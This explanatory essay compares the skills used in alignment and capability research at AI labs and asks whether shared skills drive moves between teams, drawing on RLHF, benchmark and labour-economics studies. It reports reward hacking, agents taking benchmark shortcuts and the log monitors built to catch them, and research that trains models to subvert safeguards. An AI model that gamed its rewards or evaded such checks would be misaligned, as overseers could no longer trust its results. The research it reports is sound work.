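# How skills shared by alignment and capability research lead AI labs to reassign researchers

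## What the two kinds of research are, and the claim to be tested

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ researchers for two broad purposes. Capability research aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Alignment research aims to make them pursue what their developers or users intend. Separate teams often do the two kinds of research, but people move between them. In July 2024, for example, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, who led its preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic risks, to work on AI reasoning. One possible explanation for such moves is that both jobs require the same skills.

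### The basic terms

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in text from the web, books and code. This text often contains 5 to 50 trillion fragments, according to Nathan Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026). The pretrained model can do little except continue text. In Lambert's example, a pretrained model given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was" continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Post-training covers all later training and turns the text predictor into a usable assistant or agent. A post-trained version of the same model answers with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

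Much of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Methods differ in where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) calls RLHF "the canonical alignment technique" for generative models. In mathematics and programming, a lab can replace the human judges with software that checks the final answer or runs the tests. A task that comes with a setting and such an automatic grader is an RL environment.

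An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and elicitation means getting the model to show its full ability on that test. Evaluation has become a large field. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 34 papers under capability evaluations alone, and has separate groups for autonomy, weapons of mass destruction and models' awareness of their own situation. Testing for dangerous capabilities is part of safety research, which is broader than alignment and also includes safeguards and monitoring.

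An alignment researcher might train a language model to subvert one of the lab's own safety techniques and measure how well it succeeds, or write scripts that efficiently produce evaluation questions. Both examples come from Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. A capability researcher might compare how efficiently variants of the Transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, use computing power. They might also scale a training job to thousands of chips and design it to survive hardware faults. These examples come from another Anthropic advertisement, *Research Engineer, Pre-training*.

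Alignment and capability researchers both run experiments on language models, but they judge success differently. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research tries to raise average performance and demonstrate what a system can do, while alignment research has to produce evidence about what a system will not do, even in the worst case, such as when an adversary pushes it. On this view, the 0.1% of cases that a system fails on a benchmark are more informative than its score of 99.9%.

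The definitions still don't cleanly separate the two kinds of research. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a chess program whose makers intend it to win. A version that wins more often is both more capable and closer to its makers' intentions. Defining each kind of research by its purpose avoids this problem, but purposes are often mixed and hard for outsiders to check. Applied alignment, meaning alignment work on the models a company sells, usually also makes those models more useful to customers. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to projects that serve both ends, includes interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network), evaluation, and scalable oversight (the supervision of models on work too hard for people to check unaided).

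Richard Ngo, who worked on DeepMind's safety team and later at OpenAI, goes further in *What just happened?* (2026), arguing that the distinction between the two kinds of research has lost most of its meaning. That seems too strong as a description of the jobs, since attacking a safeguard and speeding up a training run are different work. But the blurred distinction is a serious problem for anyone counting moves, because a researcher who goes from applied alignment to a product team may have switched to capability research or may be doing much the same work as before.

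### How alignment became an experimental field

Until about 2016, much alignment research was theoretical. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, guided its work by asking which parts of alignment would remain unsolved even if the problem were far simpler. This work took mathematics and philosophy. People who were good at it had no particular advantage in training neural networks, so labs had little reason to want them on capability teams.

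*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was an early step away from theory. Its researchers, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set aside extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which they thought could lead to imprecise speculation, and described five problems "ready for experimentation today". One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well by gaming the measure of success. The paper's example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess and so disables its own vision. Studying this in practice requires an agent that learns from reward and someone who knows how to train one. Reward hacking has since become an everyday engineering concern. Anthropic, for example, has advertised for engineers to build systems that detect it automatically.

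A year later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach novel behaviours such as a backflip. This was the founding experiment of deep-learning RLHF, and the researchers gave both alignment and capability reasons for it. They cited concern about systems whose objectives diverge from human values, and they observed that many useful tasks have no reward function that anyone can write down, so solving this problem would greatly extend the reach of reinforcement learning.

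Researchers first applied RLHF to language models in 2019, and in 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT, a model tuned to follow instructions, made it the standard method. Such experiments also gave alignment researchers a reason to want stronger models. Ngo cites a 2019 interview in which Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, said the lab wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe empirical work as dominant in the field. They say labs have a commercial interest in it because alignment techniques are essential for making a model's behaviour predictable and useful.

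Labs now also need expertise in reinforcement learning (RL) for their most ambitious capability work. In 2023, many people believed that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it a format for answering. On that view, knowing how to run RL on language models was useful mainly for polishing products. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 showed performance improving steadily as more computing power went into RL. Lambert describes a later run, for an openly published reasoning model, that took about 28 days on 224 chips and was still producing gains when the team had to stop it. It is unsettled whether such training teaches new abilities or draws out ones the model already had, but labs need the expertise either way.

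The overlap is therefore fairly recent and uneven. Lambert notes that work on human preferences continues, but outside the industry's main focus, and that it develops far more slowly than the rest of post-training. This suggests that RL engineering skills transfer better than expertise in what people like. Theoretical alignment research also continues, and its researchers share far fewer skills with a pretraining team. Because the overlap is uneven, safety researchers who have the shared skills can be compared with those who do not.

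### Four routes from one side to the other

Reassignment here means any change from safety work to capability work, or the reverse. It happens in several ways, and skills can matter differently in each.

A lab may hire someone with a safety background directly into a capability job, often from another employer. This route provides the most direct evidence of which skills employers accept, because the hiring team has to judge whether the applicant can do the work. It provides weaker evidence of the applicant's motive, since they may want the pay, the employer or the city.

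Researchers initiate voluntary internal transfers. They already know the lab's code, computing clusters and people, and a manager on the new team can ask colleagues how good they are. This familiarity makes a move easier even when the two jobs require different technical skills, so an observer could easily mistake its effect for that of skill overlap.

When a lab dissolves a safety team, management ends the researchers' old jobs. The researchers can accept a new post, negotiate for a different one or leave. Skill overlap can explain the decision to dissolve the team only if managers considered how useful the researchers would be elsewhere. It may well explain who gets which post afterwards.

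In the remaining route, the researcher keeps the same title and perhaps the same manager while the project gradually turns into capability work. Ngo recalls that several researchers with alignment motives joined WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the web, partly because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest. The project became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Personnel records would not show a transfer in such a case, so any count based on job titles will be too low.

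### The claim and its rivals

The claim to be tested is that shared skills make a move from safety to capability research easy for the researcher and attractive to the lab. The researcher doesn't have to retrain or start again as a junior, and the lab gets someone who is productive within weeks, when few people it could hire have run reinforcement learning on large models. If the claim is right, then among safety researchers with similar pay offers, beliefs and management, those whose skills are closest to capability work should move most often.

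Shared skills make it easier for researchers to switch teams, but don't give them a reason to. They also make moves easier in both directions, since the same knowledge that lets an alignment researcher join a pretraining team lets a pretraining engineer join an alignment team. If more people move towards capability work, something besides shared skills must explain the difference, even if it is only the larger number of openings.

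Several other explanations could supply it, or could account for the moves without any help from shared skills.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill overlap | RL and large-model specialists move more often than theorists or policy staff from the same team | Theorists and policy staff move just as often |
| Higher pay | Moves follow pay gaps and slow down where safety jobs pay as much | Many people move without a raise |
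| Prestige | Researchers go to the most visible projects, even at equal pay | Many go to obscure infrastructure work |
| Access to computing power | Departures rise after a lab cuts a safety team's share of chips | Well-supplied safety teams lose just as many people |
| Changed beliefs about risk | Researchers express the new view before they move | The new view appears only afterwards |
| Management decisions | Many people move at once, whatever their wishes | Moves are scattered and begin with the researcher |

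The rival explanations are all plausible. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* lists money and competition among the forces that drive capability work, and adds that such work is often more fun because it produces tangible results, such as a falling error curve or a newly fluent model. Ngo admits that prestige and closeness to power played a large part in the decision to join OpenAI.

Beliefs are the hardest to handle. Some researchers concerned about safety have argued that faster progress now reduces an "overhang", a stock of unused resources that could later produce a sudden and dangerous jump in ability. Someone who sincerely believes this has a safety reason to do capability work. Ngo suspects that many people adopted such arguments because the arguments justified what they already wanted to do. Explanations given after changing jobs are therefore weak evidence, much weaker than dated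 statements from before the move.

The explanations also work together. High pay for RL specialists is partly a result of demand for their skills, and a lab will offer a capability salary only to someone it believes can do the job. A raise therefore doesn't rule out skill overlap as a reason for a researcher's move. Having the right skills isn't enough to establish it either, so comparisons between researchers help more than single cases. The dissolution of a team is especially informative because one decision ends everyone's old job at about the same time. Skills probably affected where people went if the RL specialists join capability teams while the theorists and policy staff leave the company, but probably didn't if every group splits between those destinations in the same proportions.

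Any such comparison needs to include researchers who stayed in safety work as well as those who left. The press covers well-known researchers who switch between safety and capability work, but usually not those who turn down capability jobs. A list of prominent moves therefore cannot by itself show how often safety researchers move, or whether those with transferable skills move more than the rest.

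## Comparing the technical work task by task

Researchers can move easily between alignment and capability work only if the daily tasks are alike. Both involve training models on human preferences, building RL environments, designing evaluations, and running large training experiments. The engineering is very similar, and the jobs differ more in what researchers choose to measure and why.

### Training a model on human preferences

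*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team used RLHF to turn the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. This part of the training used about 13,000 prompts.

The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. A capability team does the same work at this step. It chooses prompts, writes instructions for the labellers and checks how often they agree with one another, which here was about 73% of the time. The two kinds of team differ in what they tell labellers to prioritise. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when they collected training data, but told labellers to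 put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A team that cared only about satisfying customers could have used the same process and changed a few pages of instructions.

Next, the team trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt x and an answer and returns a single number, r. When people preferred answer a to answer b, the training loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

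where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that people prefer a. If both answers score the same, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If a scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If a scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training reduces the average loss over all the pairs, which pushes the scores of preferred answers up and those of rejected answers down.

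The difficulties here were ordinary machine-learning problems, and solving them takes the same skills whatever the labellers prefer. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted (fitted its training examples too closely) after a single pass through the data. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, which saved computing power too. Training could also become unstable for a reward model as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the team used one with 6 billion.

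In the last step the model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and RL adjusts the model to maximise, on average,

r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here y is the model's answer, π(y | x) is the probability the model now gives that answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability it gave before RL began. The term after the minus sign penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty limits reward hacking, which is possible because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Capability researchers try to prevent reward hacking because it makes the product worse. Alignment researchers try to prevent it too, but they also study it as a small, observable case of a system pursuing the wrong objective.

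RL also made the model worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss the team called an "alignment tax". Mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the RL removed much of this loss and worked better than raising β.

Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of plain GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no fine-tuning. The result held when the team gave GPT-3 a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* incorrectly describes the losing model as fine-tuned with supervision. The team used the fine-tuned 175-billion model only as the baseline for measuring every model's win rate. At equal size, labellers chose InstructGPT over plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and over GPT-3 with the helpful prompt 71% of the time.

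Safety improved less consistently. InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a given text (21% against 41%). It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, no fewer without that instruction, and more when instructed to be toxic.

Ngo argues that this engineering differed very little from what a far-sighted capability researcher would have done. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, thinks RLHF mattered less to the industry than this suggests. In a passage Ngo quotes, Christiano says ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good example dialogues. The InstructGPT results count somewhat against this view, since labellers preferred models trained with RL to models trained only to imitate good answers, but their preferences can't show how much RL contributed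 to ChatGPT's popularity.

The paper also contains a business case for employing such people. The RL run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing more in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for OpenAI's customers at the time.

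Preference training has since become easier with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Lambert estimates that DPO achieves at least 80% of the full method's performance for far less money and effort, and says it was the dominant preference-training method for openly available models in 2024. In RL with automatic grading, the hard part is building good tasks and graders.

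### Building environments and closing their loopholes

SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark, shows what an RL environment contains. Each task gives the model a real code repository and a description of a reported problem. The model edits the code, and hidden tests check that the problem is fixed and that nothing else has broken. SWE-bench is an evaluation, but a lab that used the test results as a reward would have a training environment.

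Whoever builds an evaluation has to collect tasks, package the software so that it runs reliably, write the grader, run a model, and read the transcripts to learn why it passed or failed. The grader is the difficult part. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task based on a user's report that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test accepted only code that issued a warning whose exact wording nobody could have guessed from the report.

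Graders can also be too lax. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of a later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. In 9.4% of its tasks, the reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Faulty graders distort scores when used in evaluation and affect what the model learns when used in training.

Much of the work consists of anticipating shortcuts. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) tests AI agents on 75 old competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. An agent might write down answers it remembers instead of training a model, so the rules forbid this, and a tool based on another language model searches the agent's logs for violations. An agent might also copy a published solution, so software compares its code with 50 leading public solutions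 to the same competition and disqualifies anything more than 60% similar. A capability researcher who builds a training environment has to anticipate the same shortcuts.

A capability researcher who has closed a loophole in one environment can move on to the next. An alignment researcher may want to reopen the loophole, train a model that exploits it, and see whether the behaviour spreads to other tasks. This takes the same engineering plus a hypothesis about how the model will generalise.

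A more ambitious remedy is to grade the reasoning as well as the answer. A model can reach a correct answer through faulty steps, and a grader that checks only the answer will reward it anyway. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared this outcome supervision with process supervision, in which the reward model learns from feedback on every step. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to hard mathematics problems, and human labellers supplied about 800,000 labels marking individual steps as positive, negative or neutral. The OpenAI team concentrated the labellers' effort on wrong solutions that its current reward model rated highly, because labels on those were the most useful for training it.

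The resulting model estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of about 60%. Lightman and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of many solutions, then counted how often the pick was right. They did not use RL to improve the model that wrote the solutions.

The process-supervised model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It succeeded on 72.9% of more than 200 questions from recent school exams and maths contests, compared with 63.8% for outcome supervision and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had trained on different data, so the team also ran a controlled comparison using smaller models, with the large process-supervised model doing the labelling instead of humans. Process supervision did better than outcome supervision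 at every quantity of data.

Lightman and colleagues presented this as good news for alignment. Process supervision rewards reasoning that people endorse and can follow. In their experiment it also improved performance, so its alignment tax was negative. They cautioned that the result might not extend beyond mathematics. By the end of the year, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) had included process supervision in a survey of ways to make models more capable, crediting it with a gain of about 8% over outcome supervision.

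Later reasoning models nevertheless relied heavily on automatic checks of outcomes, a method popularised in 2025 by DeepSeek's R1 model, according to Lambert. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) also gives a theoretical reason to doubt that process supervision has a lasting performance advantage. It proves that, under standard assumptions about the training data, RL from outcomes is statistically no harder than RL from steps, up to factors that grow polynomially with the length of the task. These factors can be large in practice. But if the performance gain disappears, labs lose their commercial reason to choose process supervision, even though its safety advantage remains. Skill in designing rewards is useful to labs in either case.

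### Designing evaluations and drawing out full ability

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* to track capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In 2024 its risk categories included model autonomy, and the ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key component of the medium risk level in that category. SWE-bench was one way to measure that ability, but its faulty graders made models look weaker than they were.

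OpenAI recruited 93 software developers to check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people reviewing each. It discarded a task if any reviewer found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them, and published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. The best score for its model GPT-4o rose from 16% to 33.2%. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the improvement did not come just from dropping the hardest ones. Underestimating a model's abilities is especially dangerous in safety evaluation, because a company may release the model without the safeguards it needs. Capability researchers also dislike underestimates, because they hide progress.

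A sound test still needs elicitation, and much depends on the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it open files, run code and try again. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a smaller version of SWE-bench with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. Chan and colleagues found the same pattern on MLE-bench, where an attempt succeeds if it would have earned at least a bronze medal in the original Kaggle competition. GPT-4o succeeded in 0.8% and 4.4% of competitions with two general-purpose scaffolds and in 8.7% with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle. The general-purpose scaffolds often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, although they had 24 hours, while AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its score.

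Repeated attempts help as well. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs at a task, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that wins a medal in 2 of 16 runs has a 12.5% chance with one attempt and a 77% chance with eight. Averaged over all 75 competitions, OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model Chan and colleagues tested, went from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. Extra time gave GPT-4o a smaller boost, from 8.7% in 24 hours to 11.8% in 100. A second graphics chip made little difference, and the team found no sign in the logs it read that the model had tried to use it.

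A capability researcher who wants a model to win more competitions would run almost the same experiments as a safety evaluator. The safety evaluator is looking for the most that a determined user could get out of the model, while the capability researcher is looking for improvements to keep. The safety evaluator must also decide what score is dangerous, and knowing how to build scaffolds is little help with that decision.

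Chan and colleagues proposed MLE-bench as a measure of autonomy for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ten people, including Mądry, co-authored both MLE-bench and SWE-bench Verified. Both tests soon became standard measures of capability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls that benchmark "a standard metric reported in frontier model releases". By then the best score on it had reached 80.9%.

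OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Its reviewers had examined 138 tasks that its model o3 could not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Every leading model the company tested could also reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Epoch AI, which independently tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scores on that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The company says such benchmark results inform both its tracking of model progress and its decisions about safety.

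Progress on MLE-bench has been just as fast. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports medals in 76.0% of the competitions, with 48 hours for each and newer models than Chan and colleagues had. Researchers now use the benchmark's 22 easier competitions to test training methods. *MLExpert* (2026) trains models specifically for machine-learning engineering and uses these competitions as its main test. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) also tests its agents on them.

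This is strong evidence that one design can serve both purposes. It is weaker evidence about staff, because a developer can download MLE-bench without hiring anyone who built it. And SWE-bench was already a capability benchmark when OpenAI adapted it for safety. Still, the people who repaired it had to understand graders, scaffolds and how models fail, and so must a team training coding agents.

### Running and debugging large experiments

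All of this work involves training runs or long tests that can fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. A researcher usually tries an idea on a small model first, then scales up and looks for the cause if the results seem odd. Lightman and colleagues used small models with about 200 times less pretraining than GPT-4, which made controlled comparisons affordable. They found that their reward models trained stably only with low learning rates, meaning small adjustments at each step. Repeatedly retraining the model that chose which solutions to label made the process unstable, and they could not work out why. Pretraining engineers also have to diagnose this kind of unexplained instability.

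Alignment and capability work differ more in scale than in method. Fine-tuning InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3. According to *What just happened?*, the GPT-3 effort scaled up to 10,000 chips. An alignment researcher who has only fine-tuned existing models has little practice keeping so many chips working together. The difference in scale is shrinking as labs enlarge their reinforcement learning runs.

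Capability and alignment researchers can also want opposite results from a training run. Capability researchers want the model to get better, while alignment researchers may want it to misbehave in a controlled way, so that they can study how the behaviour arises and whether further training removes it.

*Capabilities ∩ alignment research* advises alignment researchers to learn the infrastructure of the newest models because this speeds up their work and helps them get it into products. A researcher who follows that advice also becomes easier to reassign.

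These engineering skills may not stay scarce. Chan and colleagues chose the MLE-bench competitions to reflect the everyday skills of engineers at leading labs, and AI agents can now win medals in three-quarters of those competitions. If AI takes over more of the routine experimentation, researchers will be valued more for their judgement about which experiments to run, and the two jobs differ more in that judgement than in engineering.

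### Correlated scores and shared skills

Another way to compare the two fields is to check whether more capable models also do better on safety tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) did this for a wide range of benchmarks. It combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score per model. The weights came from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores along which the models differ most. This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' scores.

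They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. The correlation is 100% if the order is the same and −100% if it is exactly reversed. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the team treated anything below 40% as low. A higher score on every safety benchmark means a safer model.

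| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on scalable oversight | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
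| HarmBench with GCG attacks | Resisting text that an algorithm has optimised to defeat refusals | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating a user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues tested largely tracked general capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, report higher scores on these benchmarks and present this as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. How closely a safety score tracks capability also depends on the measure used. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy across language models. Another measure, which isolates the error in the stated confidence, had a correlation of only 20.1%.

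These figures come from comparing models, many of which differ greatly in size. They don't show that a given safety technique works only by making a model more capable. The study also omits interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks to test.

For staffing, shared skills matter more than correlated scores, and a task can have either one without the other. GPQA scores rise with capability, but writing its questions requires advanced knowledge of biology, physics or chemistry, which most machine-learning engineers lack. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, yet a researcher trying to reduce it might collect preference data and fine-tune a model, using nearly the same skills as a product team.

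Ren and colleagues get closer to the question of skills when they say that some safety papers are "one reframing and a new author list away" from passing as capability papers. If so, the people who write them could probably do capability work. But this observation is about how the field labels papers, and the correlations don't test it.

### Where the overlap is weak

Threat modelling means working out how an AI system could lead to serious harm, who might cause it and what currently stops them. When OpenAI chose SWE-bench to help measure autonomy, someone had to decide why autonomy mattered and what level of it called for stronger safeguards. Neither can be worked out from a SWE-bench score of 33.2%. A biologist modelling the threat from biological weapons needs to know which steps are hardest for an attacker and whether a model's advice would help with them. A capability team might hire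 the same biologist to write science questions, but would have much less use for the analysis of attackers.

Alignment theory also offers few transferable skills. Theorists who ask what would keep a far more capable future system under human control have no such system to experiment on. Exceptions include theory about today's neural networks, which researchers can test on real ones, and the theorem about outcome and process supervision, which bears directly on how labs might train models.

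Interpretability is harder to classify. Mechanistic interpretability, its most detailed form, has probably contributed little to capability so far. Several major advances were made without knowing what any particular neuron does. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla research corrected an earlier mistake about how to divide computing power between a larger model and more data. The Transformer came from trying to do more of the computation in parallel. Some standard training methods grew out of classical mathematics for minimizing functions.

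This may change as the methods improve. An explanation of why a model fails at a kind of reasoning might suggest how to fix it, and capability researchers can use ideas from interpretability papers written for other purposes. Most interpretability findings to date seem unlikely to have mattered much for capability, because many well-funded people already work on it directly. But that is a weak basis for predicting what a much better science of neural networks would make possible.

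Interpretability researchers may be able to do capability work even if their findings don't improve models. Those who have written software to run experiments inside a lab's largest models have more of the useful engineering skills than those who mostly work out by hand what small networks are doing.

The table ranks subfields by how much of their daily work a capability team could also use. The ratings are judgements, and people within a subfield vary. For example, an RLHF specialist who mainly writes labelling instructions may be less useful to a pretraining team than an interpretability researcher who builds infrastructure.

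| Subfield | Overlap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and other preference training | Very high | Both sides use the same data collection, reward models and training code; alignment researchers may ask labellers for different things |
| RL environments and reward hacking | Very high | Capability training needs graders that models cannot game |
| Evaluations of coding and autonomy | High | Developers use the same tests and scaffolds to improve their agents |
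| Process supervision and scalable oversight | High | Better feedback on hard problems can raise performance; supervising systems that outperform people raises further questions |
| Training models to misbehave for study | Fairly high | The fine-tuning is the same, but the hypotheses and measures of success differ |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Medium | Attacks and defences use machine-learning methods, but skill at defeating refusals does little to make a model more capable |
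| Interpretability | Medium to low | Experiments on large models build useful engineering skills; detailed analysis of small networks builds fewer |
| Evaluations of biological and chemical risk | Medium to low | Running the tests takes familiar engineering; designing them takes specialist scientific knowledge |
| Threat modelling | Low | It depends on knowledge of attackers, institutions and existing safeguards |
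| Alignment theory | Low | It relies on mathematics and philosophy, with little practice in training models; theory about current learning methods is an exception |

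## Job advertisements, pay and the economics of transferable skills

Researchers can move between alignment and capability research because the daily work is similar. Whether they gain by moving depends on how useful all their skills are in each job, including the skills the jobs don't share, and on what each job pays. Economists have modeled this for ordinary occupations, and labs' job advertisements provide some of the numbers.

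### How employers value a mixture of skills

Economists use the term human capital for skills and knowledge that raise a person's future income. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, called training general if it is useful at many firms. For example, a machinist trained in the army can use the same skills at a steel or aircraft company. Specific training, such as learning whom to ask to get something done at a firm, raises a worker's output only at that firm.

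The distinction affects who pays for training. In a competitive market, a firm has to match what its workers could earn elsewhere. If training makes a worker equally more productive everywhere, rival offers rise by the full amount and the firm that provided the training gains nothing from it. Becker concluded that firms provide perfectly general training only when trainees bear the cost, by accepting a lower wage while they learn:

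W = MP − C

Here MP is the value of what the trainee could have produced without spending time on training, and C is the full cost of the training, including the output lost during it.

All AI labs need experience with RL on large models, so it is close to a general skill among them. By Becker's reasoning, a lab must pay an alignment researcher with this experience as much as the best capability job would, or lose them. If the researcher stays for less, they lack something the capability job needs, they value alignment work enough to accept lower pay, or competition for them is weak.

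Most jobs need several general skills at once. Lazear (2003), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, gives the example of a start-up selling tax software, whose managers had to know some tax law, some economics and some Java programming. Many employers want each of these skills, but few want all three in the same proportions, so a manager who leaves will probably find that the next job makes little use of one of them. In Lazear's model, a worker with amounts A and B of two skills can earn

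y = λA + (1 − λ)B

at a given firm, where λ is the weight that the firm puts on skill A. A worker who moves from a firm with weight λ₁ to one with weight λ₂ loses

(λ₁ − λ₂)(A − B)

and gains if this number is negative.

The illustration below uses invented numbers. Skill A is engineering for large training runs, and skill B is judgement about how AI systems could fail. Both are valued in thousands of dollars a year. Skill A has a weight of 0.6 in the alignment job and 0.8 in the capability job.

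| Researcher | Engineering (A) | Safety judgement (B) | Alignment job | Capability job | Effect of moving to capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL specialist | 500 | 400 | 460 | 480 | +20 |
| Alignment theorist | 100 | 500 | 260 | 180 | −80 |

With these weights alone, the RL specialist has little reason to move. Suppose capability teams pay 30% more for the same productivity. The specialist's capability offer rises to $624,000, $164,000 more than the alignment job pays. The theorist's offer rises to $234,000, still $26,000 less than the theorist earns now. The higher pay gives the specialist a reason to move but not the theorist, because their skills differ. If alignment teams paid the 30% premium instead, the specialist would earn $598,000 there and have a strong reason to stay.

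Researchers also choose which skills to develop, partly according to where they expect to work. In Lazear's model, the return on learning a little more of skill A is

pλ₁ + (1 − p)λ̄

where p is the chance of staying in the current job and λ̄ is the average weight on skill A elsewhere. Suppose that every alternative is a capability job with a weight of 0.8. An alignment researcher who is 90% sure of staying then gets a return of 0.62 on further engineering skill, while one who puts the chance at 50% gets 0.70 and so has more reason to learn engineering. This complicates any comparison of who leaves. If RL specialists move to capability work more often than theorists, part of the reason may be that people who already expected to move chose to specialise in RL.

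### Evidence from other occupations

Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, tested whether shared tasks guide job changes in practice. They used German surveys that asked about 30,000 employees at a time which of 19 tasks they performed, such as repairing, teaching or planning. This gave each of 64 occupations a profile, consisting of the share of its workers who did each task. They measured the distance between two occupations as

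distance = 1 − Σ qⱼrⱼ / √(Σ qⱼ² · Σ rⱼ²)

where qⱼ and rⱼ are the shares of workers who do task j in the two occupations. Identical profiles have a distance of 0, and occupations with no tasks in common have a distance of 1. Paper processing and printing were the closest pair, at 0.002. Banking and unskilled construction work were the furthest apart.

Gathmann and Schönberg used social security records to follow the careers of more than 100,000 men from 1975 to 2001. They compared the men's moves between occupations with the moves expected if people had picked new occupations at random, in proportion to the number of workers in each. The men's old and new occupations involved much more similar tasks than random moves would have produced. Moves later in their careers were between even more similar occupations, especially among university graduates, who had more to lose by leaving familiar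 tasks behind.

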